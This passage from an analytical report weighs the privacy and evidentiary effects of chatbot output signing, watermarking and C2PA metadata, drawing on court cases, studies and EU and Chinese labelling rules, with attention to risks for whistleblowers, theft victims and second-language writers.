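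The study shows that doubt can matter, but it overstates how much deniability would help after a real leak. The jurors had one screenshot and no other evidence. The researchers had first tried a story about a politician's messages leaking to the press, but the four people who tested it struggled to decide without knowing more about the politician. Readers of a real leak would look for that context. A verdict also has to be "guilty" or "not guilty", whereas an employer who is unsure about a stolen chat can quietly pass someone over for promotion. On the other hand, the surveys predate ChatGPT's release, and people may now be quicker to suspect a fake.

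In everyday situations, people trusted messages even when they distrusted the person showing them. Yadav, Gosain and Seamons (2023), in *Cryptographic Deniability*, surveyed 664 people in the US about WhatsApp, which uses deniable encryption. Participants imagined being told that someone had spoken badly of them, and rated their trust in the claim from 1 to 10. When they distrusted the accuser and trusted the accused, the average rating was 2.9 if the accuser only made the claim, and 6.2 if the accuser showed them the message in the app.

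People even believed messages that they didn't remember writing. In another scenario, someone the participant distrusted claimed that the participant owed $50 for a dinner. Average trust was 4.5 when the claim was only spoken and 7.7 when the person showed a message in which the participant had apparently admitted the debt. Believing that messages were easy to forge made little difference to the scores. People would probably be similarly inclined to trust a thief's screenshots of a chatbot.

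Hands-on experience can weaken this trust. Rajendran, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Deniable Encrypted Messaging*, built a version of the messaging app Signal that let users change the text, sender and time of any message on their own phone. They asked 35 students to judge a rent dispute between two roommates. After seeing one roommate's phone, 71% had a strong opinion about who was right. That fell to 20% after they saw the other roommate's phone, which showed a different version of the conversation, and tried the editing feature. The study can't separate the effect of the feature from that of the contradictory phone, and if a thief copies a chatbot user's laptop, the user may have no second version to show.

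### What people say they want

Cryptographers have disagreed about deniability for years. Yadav and colleagues analysed an online discussion from December 2014 in which 19 experts exchanged 81 messages about it. In *Value of deniability*, one participant, dkg (2014), asked designers, "please don't make things any worse than they already are," without presenting deniability as a feature to advertise. Another contributor thought that deniability is closer to what users expect than permanent proof is.

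In a survey by Yadav and colleagues, about 60% of participants wanted only messages whose senders couldn't disown them, and 13% wanted only deniable ones. Nearly everyone could describe a time when they had needed proof, and 61% could describe a time when they had needed deniability. The researchers warn that earlier questions about verifying senders may have influenced these answers.

The participants were also thinking of messages from other people, such as a landlord or a business partner. The closest equivalent in a chat with an AI model is the model's answers, so the survey supports signing the answers more than signing the user's questions.

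Yadav and colleagues also take their results as a challenge to Green's proposal to publish old email keys, because only 2% of participants, about three people, preferred proof that expires. They put that question only to the 23% who wanted a mixture of properties, so the result is weak evidence of how popular expiring signatures would be.

People may also take more risks if they think they can deny what they write. *We are currently clean on OPSEC* (2026) argues that access to encryption makes people send more messages, and more sensitive ones. It discusses the Signal group in which US officials shared sensitive information with a journalist present. The journalist's screenshots preserved messages that were no longer on the defence secretary's phone. A chatbot that advertised deniable conversations could give its users the same false confidence.

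### How courts decide whether a chat is genuine

Cryptographers often present deniability as a protection in court. In *On the Credibility of Deniable Communication in Court*, Leiken and Park (2025) found that seven of 16 recent papers on the subject did so. Leiken and Park think this is a mistake, because courts have always had to work with evidence that someone could have forged.

In US federal courts, a judge lets jurors see a chat if they could reasonably find that it is probably what the party presenting it says it is. A chat that seems 60% likely to be genuine can pass this test. The other side can then dispute it, and the jury decides how much weight it deserves. To keep the chat out, a lawyer needs a specific reason to suspect it, beyond the fact that someone could have forged it.

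In a dispute over phone messages, a participant can testify that the conversation took place, but a chatbot can't, so evidence of a chatbot conversation usually has to come from the user, an investigator, the user's device or the provider.

| Source | Who vouches for the chat | What a provider's signature would add |
|---|---|---|
| Testimony | A witness, who risks prosecution for lying | Support if the jury doubts the witness |
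| A copy of a device | An expert who certifies the copy | Evidence that nobody edited the chat before the expert copied it |
| The provider's records | The provider | Little, unless the provider is a party to the case |

Court records show that claims of forgery rarely succeed. Yadav and colleagues examined 228 US cases that mentioned WhatsApp. Chats served as evidence in 155, and no judge rejected one because someone could have forged it. In one criminal case, the defendant argued that the messages were unreliable, and the court left that question to the jury. Collins, Colombo and Huguenin-Dumittan (2025), in *Real-World Deniability in Messaging*, found 140 Swiss criminal cases that relied on WhatsApp chats. Someone disputed the messages in only two, and the judges accepted them in both. In one, the court refused to order an examination of the phones, partly because it thought the result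 wouldn't change the outcome.

Yadav and colleagues conclude that deniability is ineffective. Leiken and Park reply that the courts are working as they should, because excluding everything that someone could forge would exclude nearly all evidence, including testimony. They add that deniability still has some value because it makes the jury consider who produced the chat and whether other evidence supports it. Neither group found a case in which a defendant presented the cryptographic argument properly, so nobody knows how a real jury would respond to it. A user can't expect the lack of a signature to keep a chat out of court.

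Deleting the messages doesn't always help either. In one US case, an analyst recovered deleted WhatsApp messages from the sender's phone, and they were nearly identical to the recipients' screenshots. In a Swiss case, the judges treated the disappearance of messages as a further sign of guilt.

Collins and colleagues point out that records on company servers can also defeat deniability. *KeyForge*'s forge-on-request feature signs messages that users invent. If a server recorded those requests separately, a court could demand the records and use them to tell the forgeries from the genuine messages. A chat provider that offered this feature would also have to avoid keeping such records.

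### Chatbot conversations in recent cases

US courts increasingly see ChatGPT conversations as evidence in civil and criminal cases, according to OECD's *Private ChatGPT Conversations Used as Evidence in US Court Cases* (2026). The text of these conversations is not cryptographically signed.

In June 2026, prosecutors showed jurors a prompt that a man accused of starting the deadly Palisades Fire in Los Angeles had typed into ChatGPT (Ding and Weber, *Prosecutors paint Palisades Fire suspect as a premeditated arsonist in opening statements*, 2026). They also said that investigators had found an AI-generated image of a burning city on his phone (Firehouse, *Feds Tell Jurors Revenge Reason for Deadly Palisades Fire*, 2026). The lead investigator testified about the defendant's use of ChatGPT (MyNewsLA, *ATF Agent Reveals Palisades Arson Suspect's Fire-Focused Internet Use in Testimony*, 2026).

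The judge declared a mistrial after the jury deadlocked with ten jurors in favour of acquittal, according to the Associated Press's *Mistrial declared after jury deadlocks in arson trial* (2026). Those ten could have accepted every chat as genuine and still found no proof that the defendant lit the fire, and signing the chats would not have provided that proof.

Two other rulings concerned whether the law protects chats written while preparing a legal case. In February 2026 a federal judge let prosecutors use a defendant's conversations with Claude, although the defendant had written them to prepare for talks with lawyers, according to Axios' *Musk-OpenAI case shows chatbot evidence risk* (2026). In a civil case, a New York state judge cancelled a demand for a user's ChatGPT records because the law protected them as preparation for a lawsuit, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks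 Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026).

Chats can also help decide commercial disputes. In March 2026, Delaware's Court of Chancery found that a chief executive had followed ChatGPT's guidance in breaching a $500 million acquisition agreement, according to the law firm Alston & Bird's *Your AI Chats May Be Used Against You*.

How long a provider keeps its records matters more in court than whether it signs them, and the provider doesn't have full control over retention. In 2025, a judge in a copyright case involving The New York Times ordered OpenAI to keep output logs "that would otherwise be deleted", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *When Conversations With AI Become Evidence*. In November that year, a judge ordered the company to give the newspaper's lawyers 20 million conversations. The court considered anonymising them sufficient protection, according to Notebookcheck's *Court ruling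 against OpenAI* (2026). In February 2026, a judge told OpenAI to explain another alleged store of chat logs, according to Whitford's *OpenAI faces possible expanded ChatGPT log production as US discovery closes* (2026).

Deniability offers little protection against a prosecutor or a party to a lawsuit who can obtain the provider's records. It can offer more protection against people who can't get those records, such as thieves, blackmailers, employers and reporters.

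### Proof that users can make themselves

A provider that refuses to sign can't entirely prevent proof of what its models write, though a saved copy of the web traffic doesn't convince outsiders. Browsers connect to chatbots using TLS, the standard that encrypts web traffic, and its message authentication codes are made with secret keys that both sides share.

TLS notarisation gets round this by involving a third party, the notary, while the connection is open. TLSNotary is an open-source project that does this. A typical design works as follows:

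1. The user's software and the notary each create part of the secret keys, so neither has the complete keys. They encrypt the user's question together, using a method that hides each side's part from the other and the question from the notary.
2. The provider's server sends its encrypted answer. The user's software sends the notary a hash of exactly what arrived.
3. Only then does the notary hand over its part of the keys. The user can now read the answer but can no longer swap it for another, because the hash would not match.
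4. The notary signs a statement containing the hash and the time. The user can later reveal all or part of the conversation, and anyone who trusts the notary can check it.

The provider doesn't have to cooperate, and the connection looks ordinary to its server. The proof can also cover more than the signed record in the March 2026 proposal. If the server sends the account holder's name or email address with the chat, the user can choose to reveal that too.

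The joint calculation used in notarisation sends much more data than an ordinary connection and takes longer, especially for long questions. In the design above, the user can't read the answer while the model is writing it. The user also needs special software, and someone has to run the notary. If the user and the notary conspire, they can forge any conversation they like, so a statement from a notary run by the user's own company would convince few people. In a version with less overhead, the notary passes on the encrypted traffic and keeps a copy, but the provider can then see that many users are connecting from the same address and block them.

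The notary's statement shows only what the server sent. Like a provider's signature, it doesn't prove which model wrote the answer or rule out that the user told the model what to write.

Recording the screen is easier, but it proves less. *From Inquisitorial to Adversarial* (2025), a paper on how online platforms handle abuse reports, explains that users can change a web page before recording it. Moderators sometimes ask them to reload the page while recording, which would undo the change. Moderators generally trust phone recordings more. A fake account with the same name and picture can still fool them, and so could a fake chatbot website, so a recording should show the web address.

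Software can also record and sign every exchange automatically, linking each one to those before it so that nobody can later remove or alter one unnoticed. But this signature comes from the user's software, so it proves only what the software received, which the user could have invented. Timestamping a recording shows that it existed on a certain date but doesn't show that it is accurate.

Notarising AI sessions works best for people who expect a dispute. A researcher testing a chatbot for dangerous advice could notarise every session, and a company could do the same for its software agents. A patient who trusts an answer and learns a year later that it was wrong probably won't have notarised it. If people notarised every session just in case, anyone who stole the records would also be able to prove they were genuine.

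A thief who copies old chats from a laptop can't notarise them either, because the notary has to take part when the server sends the text. The reporter stays 60% confident that those files are authentic until other evidence changes that. Provider restraint still protects people whose archives are stolen later, so users' ability to make their own proof doesn't defeat the argument for it.

However, a chatbot's website sends old conversations again whenever the user opens them. A thief with the password, or with a stolen laptop that is still logged in, can open a year of chats with a notary present and get proof that the provider's server sent them. The patient could get the same proof of the dangerous advice if the chat is still in the account. Deleting old chats removes this opportunity for both the thief and the patient.

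## Effects on whistleblowers, journalists and other users

Whether signing or watermarking helps someone depends on who is investigating them and what records the investigator already has. The table compares four situations.

| Situation | Provider signs everything | Provider only watermarks text | Provider does neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee leaks the company's chats | A reporter can verify them, and the company can trace them faster | Little changes | The company can call them fake |
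| A source has a chatbot rewrite a statement | Little changes unless someone finds the record | Others may learn that AI wrote it and dismiss it | Only the provider's logs are a threat |
| A thief publishes someone's chats | The thief can prove they are real | Little changes | The victim can deny them |
| A chatbot's advice harms a user | The user can prove what it wrote | Little changes | The user needs screenshots or the provider's logs |

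### An employee leaks the company's chats

Suppose a manager at a medical device company asks the company's AI assistant how to describe a failed safety test so that a regulator will overlook it, and the assistant drafts the wording. A colleague with access to the manager's chats copies the conversation and gives it to a reporter.

Without a signature, the company can claim that the colleague invented the chat. This kind of denial already hurts people with real evidence. *Reclaiming Trust Together* (2026), by WITNESS, a human rights organisation that helps people document abuses on video, describes the dismissal of real footage of atrocities as a dominant threat in the conflicts it covers. A watermark would hardly help, because the colleague could have had the same model write a fake. A signed record would let the reporter verify both the question and the answer.

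The same record makes the colleague easier to find. The request ID in the March 2026 proposal leads to one exchange in the provider's logs, and nobody can remove it without breaking the signature. Even without the ID, the time narrows the search. If 10,000 employees each send 30 requests in an eight-hour day, the company makes about ten requests a second, and the token counts would probably identify the right one. That exchange belongs to the manager, so the company would then check who else had opened or exported it.

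A company that stores its employees' chats can search them for leaked text to find out who generated it, even if the text isn't signed. Savine, in *AI watermarking is not the real trap*, argues that providers' logs already link outputs to users, and that employers and litigants will exploit them before intelligence agencies do.

A short quotation from a model's output may be enough to identify the conversation it came from. Models pick their words partly at random, so a paragraph with 20 places where two words are equally likely could have about a million versions. If 50 employees ask for a summary of the same policy, each will almost certainly get different wording. Intelligence agencies sometimes create such differences on purpose, giving each suspect a slightly different copy of a document to see which one leaks.

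The colleague is therefore safest if the reporter verifies the record privately and publishes only a paraphrase. A reporter who already has the public key can verify the record offline. Downloading the key could leave a trace, particularly if the company runs its own copy of the model with its own key, since few people would request that key. Reporters could avoid this by downloading keys in bulk before they need them.

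Providers could also make signed records safer to leak. If they salted and hashed each field separately, a whistleblower could reveal the model, the question and the answer while withholding the time and the request ID. The company could still search its logs for the text, but only after obtaining it.

Signing outputs only on request protects victims of theft but is worse for whistleblowers. A whistleblower who wanted to certify a manager's output would have to request the certificate through the manager's account, which would leave a log entry. Notifying the account holder and waiting a week before issuing the certificate would help someone whose password had been stolen, but it would also warn the manager.

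### Printer dots and the Reality Winner case

Printers have marked documents in a similar way for decades. Many colour laser printers mark every page with tiny yellow dots that encode the printer's serial number and the date and time. Xerox and Canon developed the system in the mid-1980s, when people feared that colour copiers would be used to counterfeit money. The public learned of it only in 2004.

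In June 2017 the online news outlet The Intercept published a top-secret report from the US National Security Agency, which it said had arrived anonymously (*Statement on Justice Department Allegations*, 2017). Robert Graham, the researcher who later checked the Burisma email, read the printer tracking dots in the published scans and found that the pages were printed on 9 May at 6:20.

The government had already found its suspect, a contractor named Reality Winner. The outlet had contacted the agency on 30 May, and the agency notified the FBI on 1 June. According to the FBI's *Affidavit in support of arrest of Reality Leigh Winner* (2017), the agency noticed creases in the copy the outlet had shared, which suggested that someone had printed the pages and carried them out. An audit found that six people had printed the report. A check of their desk computers found that Winner had had email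 contact with the outlet (Poynter, 2017). She later pleaded guilty and was sentenced to five years and three months.

The affidavit doesn't mention the dots. Investigators may have read them, but the print logs and the emails were enough. The case shows the danger of access logs more clearly than the danger of hidden marks, though the dots could have mattered if hundreds of people had printed the report.

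The case also shows that a source is most exposed when a reporter seeks comment. The investigation began after the outlet showed the agency a copy. A reporter with a signed chat will usually want the company's comment too, and should describe the chat instead of sending the record.

Printer dots identify a particular copy of a document, so they point to the person who printed it, while a signed chat record identifies the original exchange and points to the account that asked the question. If a provider created a new signature with a new time whenever someone exported a chat, the record would also point to the person who exported it. Providers can prevent this by signing once, when the model answers, and giving everyone the same record.

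### A source uses a chatbot to hide their style

Investigators can compare the phrasing and punctuation of an anonymous statement with employees' emails. To guard against this, a source might ask a chatbot to rewrite a draft in plain language.

When a source has an AI model rewrite a statement for protection, the model chooses most of the words, so the text will carry a watermark if the provider uses one. The watermark holds no information about the user, but it can undermine the statement. A reporter who detects it may suspect that the whole story is invented, though the source can avoid this by telling the reporter about the rewrite. Once the statement is public, the source's employer might also dismiss it as AI-generated.

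Most employers couldn't easily run the test themselves, because Anthropic limits business access to its detector to selected companies that must check the watermarks on their own Claude outputs. Law enforcement is also eligible, and the police would learn from a positive result which company to ask for records. The source could reduce this risk by keeping the statement well under 200 tokens or by using a downloadable model without a watermark to reword it again.

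The provider's logs endanger a source more than the mark does, because they may contain the draft in the source's own style, under the source's account. The account may also be tied to an official identity. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Privacy Policy Adds Age and Identity Verification Language for Claude Users* reports that since July 2026 Anthropic may ask some users to verify their age or identity, which can involve a government ID and a photo.

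The EU code (Bontcheva and colleagues) requires companies that log outputs for detection to respect the obligation to protect journalists' sources. But this rule covers only logs that a company keeps to recognise its own text. It doesn't stop companies from storing chatbot conversations so that users can return to them.

Signing would make little difference to a source who uses a chatbot to write a statement for the press, because the signed record isn't copied when the source pastes the statement elsewhere. If police seized the source's laptop, a signed record could prove that the chatbot had produced that exact statement before it appeared in the press, but an unsigned copy of the chat would be almost as incriminating. The safest choice is a model that runs on the source's own computer, because no provider keeps a log.

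### A thief publishes someone's chats

If someone steals a user's chats, signing helps the thief prove that they are real, but it also helps anyone accused on the basis of forged chats. A watermark does little to help either person.

Signing could also put people other than the user at risk. Someone who asks a chatbot about a spouse's drinking or a colleague's affair reveals details about people who never agreed to the provider's terms. If providers let users turn signatures on, those people would have no say in the choice, even though readers might take a signature as proof that the claims about them were true.

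Some stolen chats already include signed material, such as the images that OpenAI's models generate. If a thief gives a reporter a chat containing such an image, the reporter can check whether the time recorded in the image matches the time of the conversation. A match makes the chat more believable but doesn't authenticate the text, since a thief could build a false conversation around a real image. Providers that want users to be able to deny their chats would have to consider the images too.

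### A user needs to prove what a chatbot wrote

Harmed users gain the most from signing and almost nothing from a watermark. Signing is riskiest for the provider. But two cases suggest that courts often don't need signatures.

Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was booking travel to a funeral, that customers could apply for the bereavement discount after buying their tickets. He bought tickets, but the airline refused the refund. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal accepted his screenshot of the chatbot's answer and ordered the airline to pay. The airline had denied responsibility for its chatbot but had not disputed that the screenshot was real.

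In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued OpenAI, quoting chats they had found on the teenager's phone. OpenAI responded that the quotations needed more context and gave the court fuller transcripts under seal. The parties disagreed about which parts mattered. Signing each exchange wouldn't have settled that, though linking each exchange to the previous one could show whether any were missing.

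Signatures would matter more when the user has only a screenshot and the company denies that it is genuine, or when the company has deleted the chat. Users in the EU can ask a company for a copy of their personal data, and the company normally has a month to reply. But this works only if the company still has the data, and the user has to rely on a copy supplied by their opponent in the dispute.

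The Air Canada case also shows a gap in the signing proposals. Many people use a chatbot run by an airline, bank or shop, with answers supplied by a model provider. The provider would send the signed record to the airline's server, and the customer would get it only if the airline passed it on. An airline that expected complaints would have little reason to do so. A rule requiring only model providers to sign would therefore fail to help many of the people it was meant for.

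### Names that travel with files

The largest study of how marks can expose people covers files, not text. WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, published in July 2026 and reviewed by about 30 experts, presents seven scenarios in which signed information about a file's origin harms someone. WITNESS takes part in C2PA and supports AI transparency rules, so it wants to fix the system, not abolish it.

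Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026) quotes a scenario about a documentary filmmaker. She enters her name, email address and country when she installs her editing software. By default, the software attaches her account details to the Content Credentials of every file she exports. She could turn this off in an advanced settings panel, but she has never opened it. She films managers confronting workers who are trying to organise and tries to send the clip anonymously to a press freedom group abroad, but the file includes her name.

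She hasn't used AI, but her distributors require software that supports Content Credentials. A system that spread partly to label AI content can therefore affect people who only edit video.

Removing names from a signed file doesn't always hide who made it. In another scenario, a human rights group strips its identity from footage of a war zone, but the file still shows which software signed it. The group signs its public archive under its own name with the same software, which few other people in the region use, so a government can work out who filmed the footage.

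According to the report, a state could also make journalists register their identity before publishing files with verified credentials, and this would require no changes to C2PA's specifications. WITNESS thinks the more likely near-term danger is a well-meaning regulator who mandates Content Credentials without understanding what personal data they can carry.

Even checking a file can leave a record. Depending on the software, the viewer's device may contact an outside server, which can log the viewer's internet address, the time and the file. C2PA's *Initial Adoption Assessment* lists the tracking of people who view media among the possible harms of the C2PA standard. *When AI Transparency Tools Might Endanger Human Rights* (Phillips, 2026) mentions a scenario in which someone loses a job opportunity for verifying content that a government disliked.

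All seven scenarios are fictional, and the study doesn't document any real case of Content Credentials exposing someone. The filmmaker's case is still convincing because it requires only a bad default setting and a user who doesn't know about it. The war-zone case is also plausible, but it requires a determined government and a small group of suspects.

Kaye and Dixon (2025) found in *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* that people can redact personal details from Content Credentials, but that software makers can build products that override this. Kaye told Fortune (2025) that many people think of the system as content labelling and may not realise how much identifying information it can hold.

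Better designs can protect signers' identities. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) describes a photographer who wants to prove that they work for a news agency without revealing which photographer they are. The agency doesn't want to be able to identify the person either, in case a court orders it to. The post's methods for such cases range from pseudonyms to full anonymity. One-time keys like Google's serve the same purpose for phone owners.

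Chatbot providers can avoid most of these problems because they don't need to record who the user is. Anthropic, for example, says the credentials on files Claude makes contain no identifying information. The risk would return if a provider let business customers add employees' names or if a law required it.

### What the EU adopted from WITNESS's proposals

WITNESS submitted changes to the second draft of the EU code in March 2026, before it published the study. It wanted the protections in the code itself, partly because the code is likely to serve as a model for countries without strong privacy laws. The final version adopted only some of them.

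| WITNESS's proposal | Final code |
|---|---|
| Keep personal information out of file metadata by default | Partly adopted, as encouragement; companies should also store any such information separately |
| Let companies remove personal information from existing metadata when the person asks or when nobody needs it | No explicit exception |
| Require a record of which tools and models handled a file, and protect personal details | The record stays optional |
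| Require developers of downloadable models to build a mark into the model | Encouraged, not required |

The missing exception for personal information could matter to someone like the filmmaker. Suppose she uses an AI tool to blur a worker's face before sending the clip. Under the code, the tool's company should preserve existing "metadata markings" where it can, and its terms should prohibit users from deliberately removing them, except for certain legitimate purposes. The draft protected all existing metadata, so the narrower final wording may let the company delete her name from the clip's metadata, but this isn't explicit.

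The code protects people who check content by requiring companies to delete submissions and encouraging them to design detectors that don't need to see the readable content. But companies may keep minimal traffic logs for a limited time to prevent abuse. Access to text detectors is often limited to approved organisations, so such a log could show which newspaper ran a check and when. Someone who obtained the log might learn that the newspaper had a leaked document before it published anything.

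According to WITNESS's *Our Work on AI*, in October 2026 WITNESS and Digital Medusa urged the European Commission not to use Content Credentials to manage copyright, because of the risks to creators' privacy and anonymity. Copyright claims depend on knowing who made a work, so this use would give companies a strong reason to attach creators' names.

### China's rules

China's rules make it easier to trace a labelled file to a person. Its Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since 1 September 2025, require both visible labels and hidden ones in file metadata. The hidden label must include the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. Online platforms must check for these labels and add their own details when they distribute the file.

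| | EU code | China |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden label in a file | Must show that AI was involved; provider, system and time encouraged | Must show that AI was involved, the provider's name or code, and a reference number |
| Logs | Optional for detection, limited to outputs, with user control | At least six months for users who receive content without a visible label |
| User's identity | No check required | Providers must verify it before letting users publish |

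Neither system requires the user's name in the label, but a provider could use China's reference number to find the request in its records, as it could with the request ID in a signed chat. Earlier Chinese rules on synthetic media, in force since January 2023, require providers to verify users' real identities, for example through a phone number or identity card. An official with a leaked image could therefore trace the number to a verified person through the provider, if it had kept records linking the two.

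A user can ask for content without the visible label. The provider may agree if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it, but must then keep a log of who received it, so making the request means the user is more certain to be recorded.

The EU and Chinese rules are both meant to tell people that AI made something, and they differ mainly in China's use of identifying numbers and identity checks. California's labels also carry a unique identifier, so a provider that kept matching logs could trace them to a user. A government that adopted the EU's marking rules and later added identity checks would end up close to the Chinese system without changing the marks much.

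### People whom a mark puts under suspicion

An accurate watermark can still lead people to the wrong conclusion. Monash Lens' *It’s not cheating, it’s quiet efficiency* points out that a watermark can't show whether someone deserves blame for using AI.

Suppose a university has 800 students who write in their first language and 200 who don't. In the first group, 80 have a chatbot write their essays. In the second, 120 write their own essays and have a chatbot translate them. A detector that caught every marked essay and no others would flag 200 students. A rule that treated every mark as cheating would wrongly punish the 120 who used the chatbot only to translate, or 60% of those flagged.

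The best evidence of harm to second-language writers comes from tests of software that detects AI text by its style. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford tested seven such detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English exam. On average the detectors wrongly labelled 61% of the essays as AI-generated. When the researchers had ChatGPT improve the essays' vocabulary, the figure fell to about 12%.

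A watermark would reverse that effect, because the original essays would pass, apart from random errors, and the improved ones would be more likely to fail. This is fairer to people who write without help but penalises those who get help with their wording. No comparable study appears to have measured how often watermarks lead to accusations against second-language writers, and the large providers' watermarks are too new for there to be much evidence.

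There is even less evidence about disabled users. Mike Masnick raises their case in Techdirt but gives no figures. Someone with dyslexia might dictate a rough draft and have a chatbot turn it into clear prose, and someone who finds typing painful might write notes and ask for full sentences. Both would produce marked text, and to explain the mark they might have to tell a teacher or an employer about a disability they had kept private.

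The AI Act's exemption for standard editing doesn't protect these users because it doesn't forbid companies from marking edited text, as CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, points out. CREATe thinks it is reasonable for a system as large as Claude not to distinguish text it wrote from text it helped with.

Signed records could help these users defend themselves. A student who had a chatbot translate an essay from Portuguese could show the teacher the signed exchange. Its input hash would match the original draft, showing that the chatbot had received a complete essay and not a one-line request to write one. The student could still have had another model write the Portuguese version, so a suspicious teacher might ask for earlier drafts or talk to the student about the essay. A student who dictated to a chatbot could also show the dictated text, but would have to reveal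 anything private it contained.
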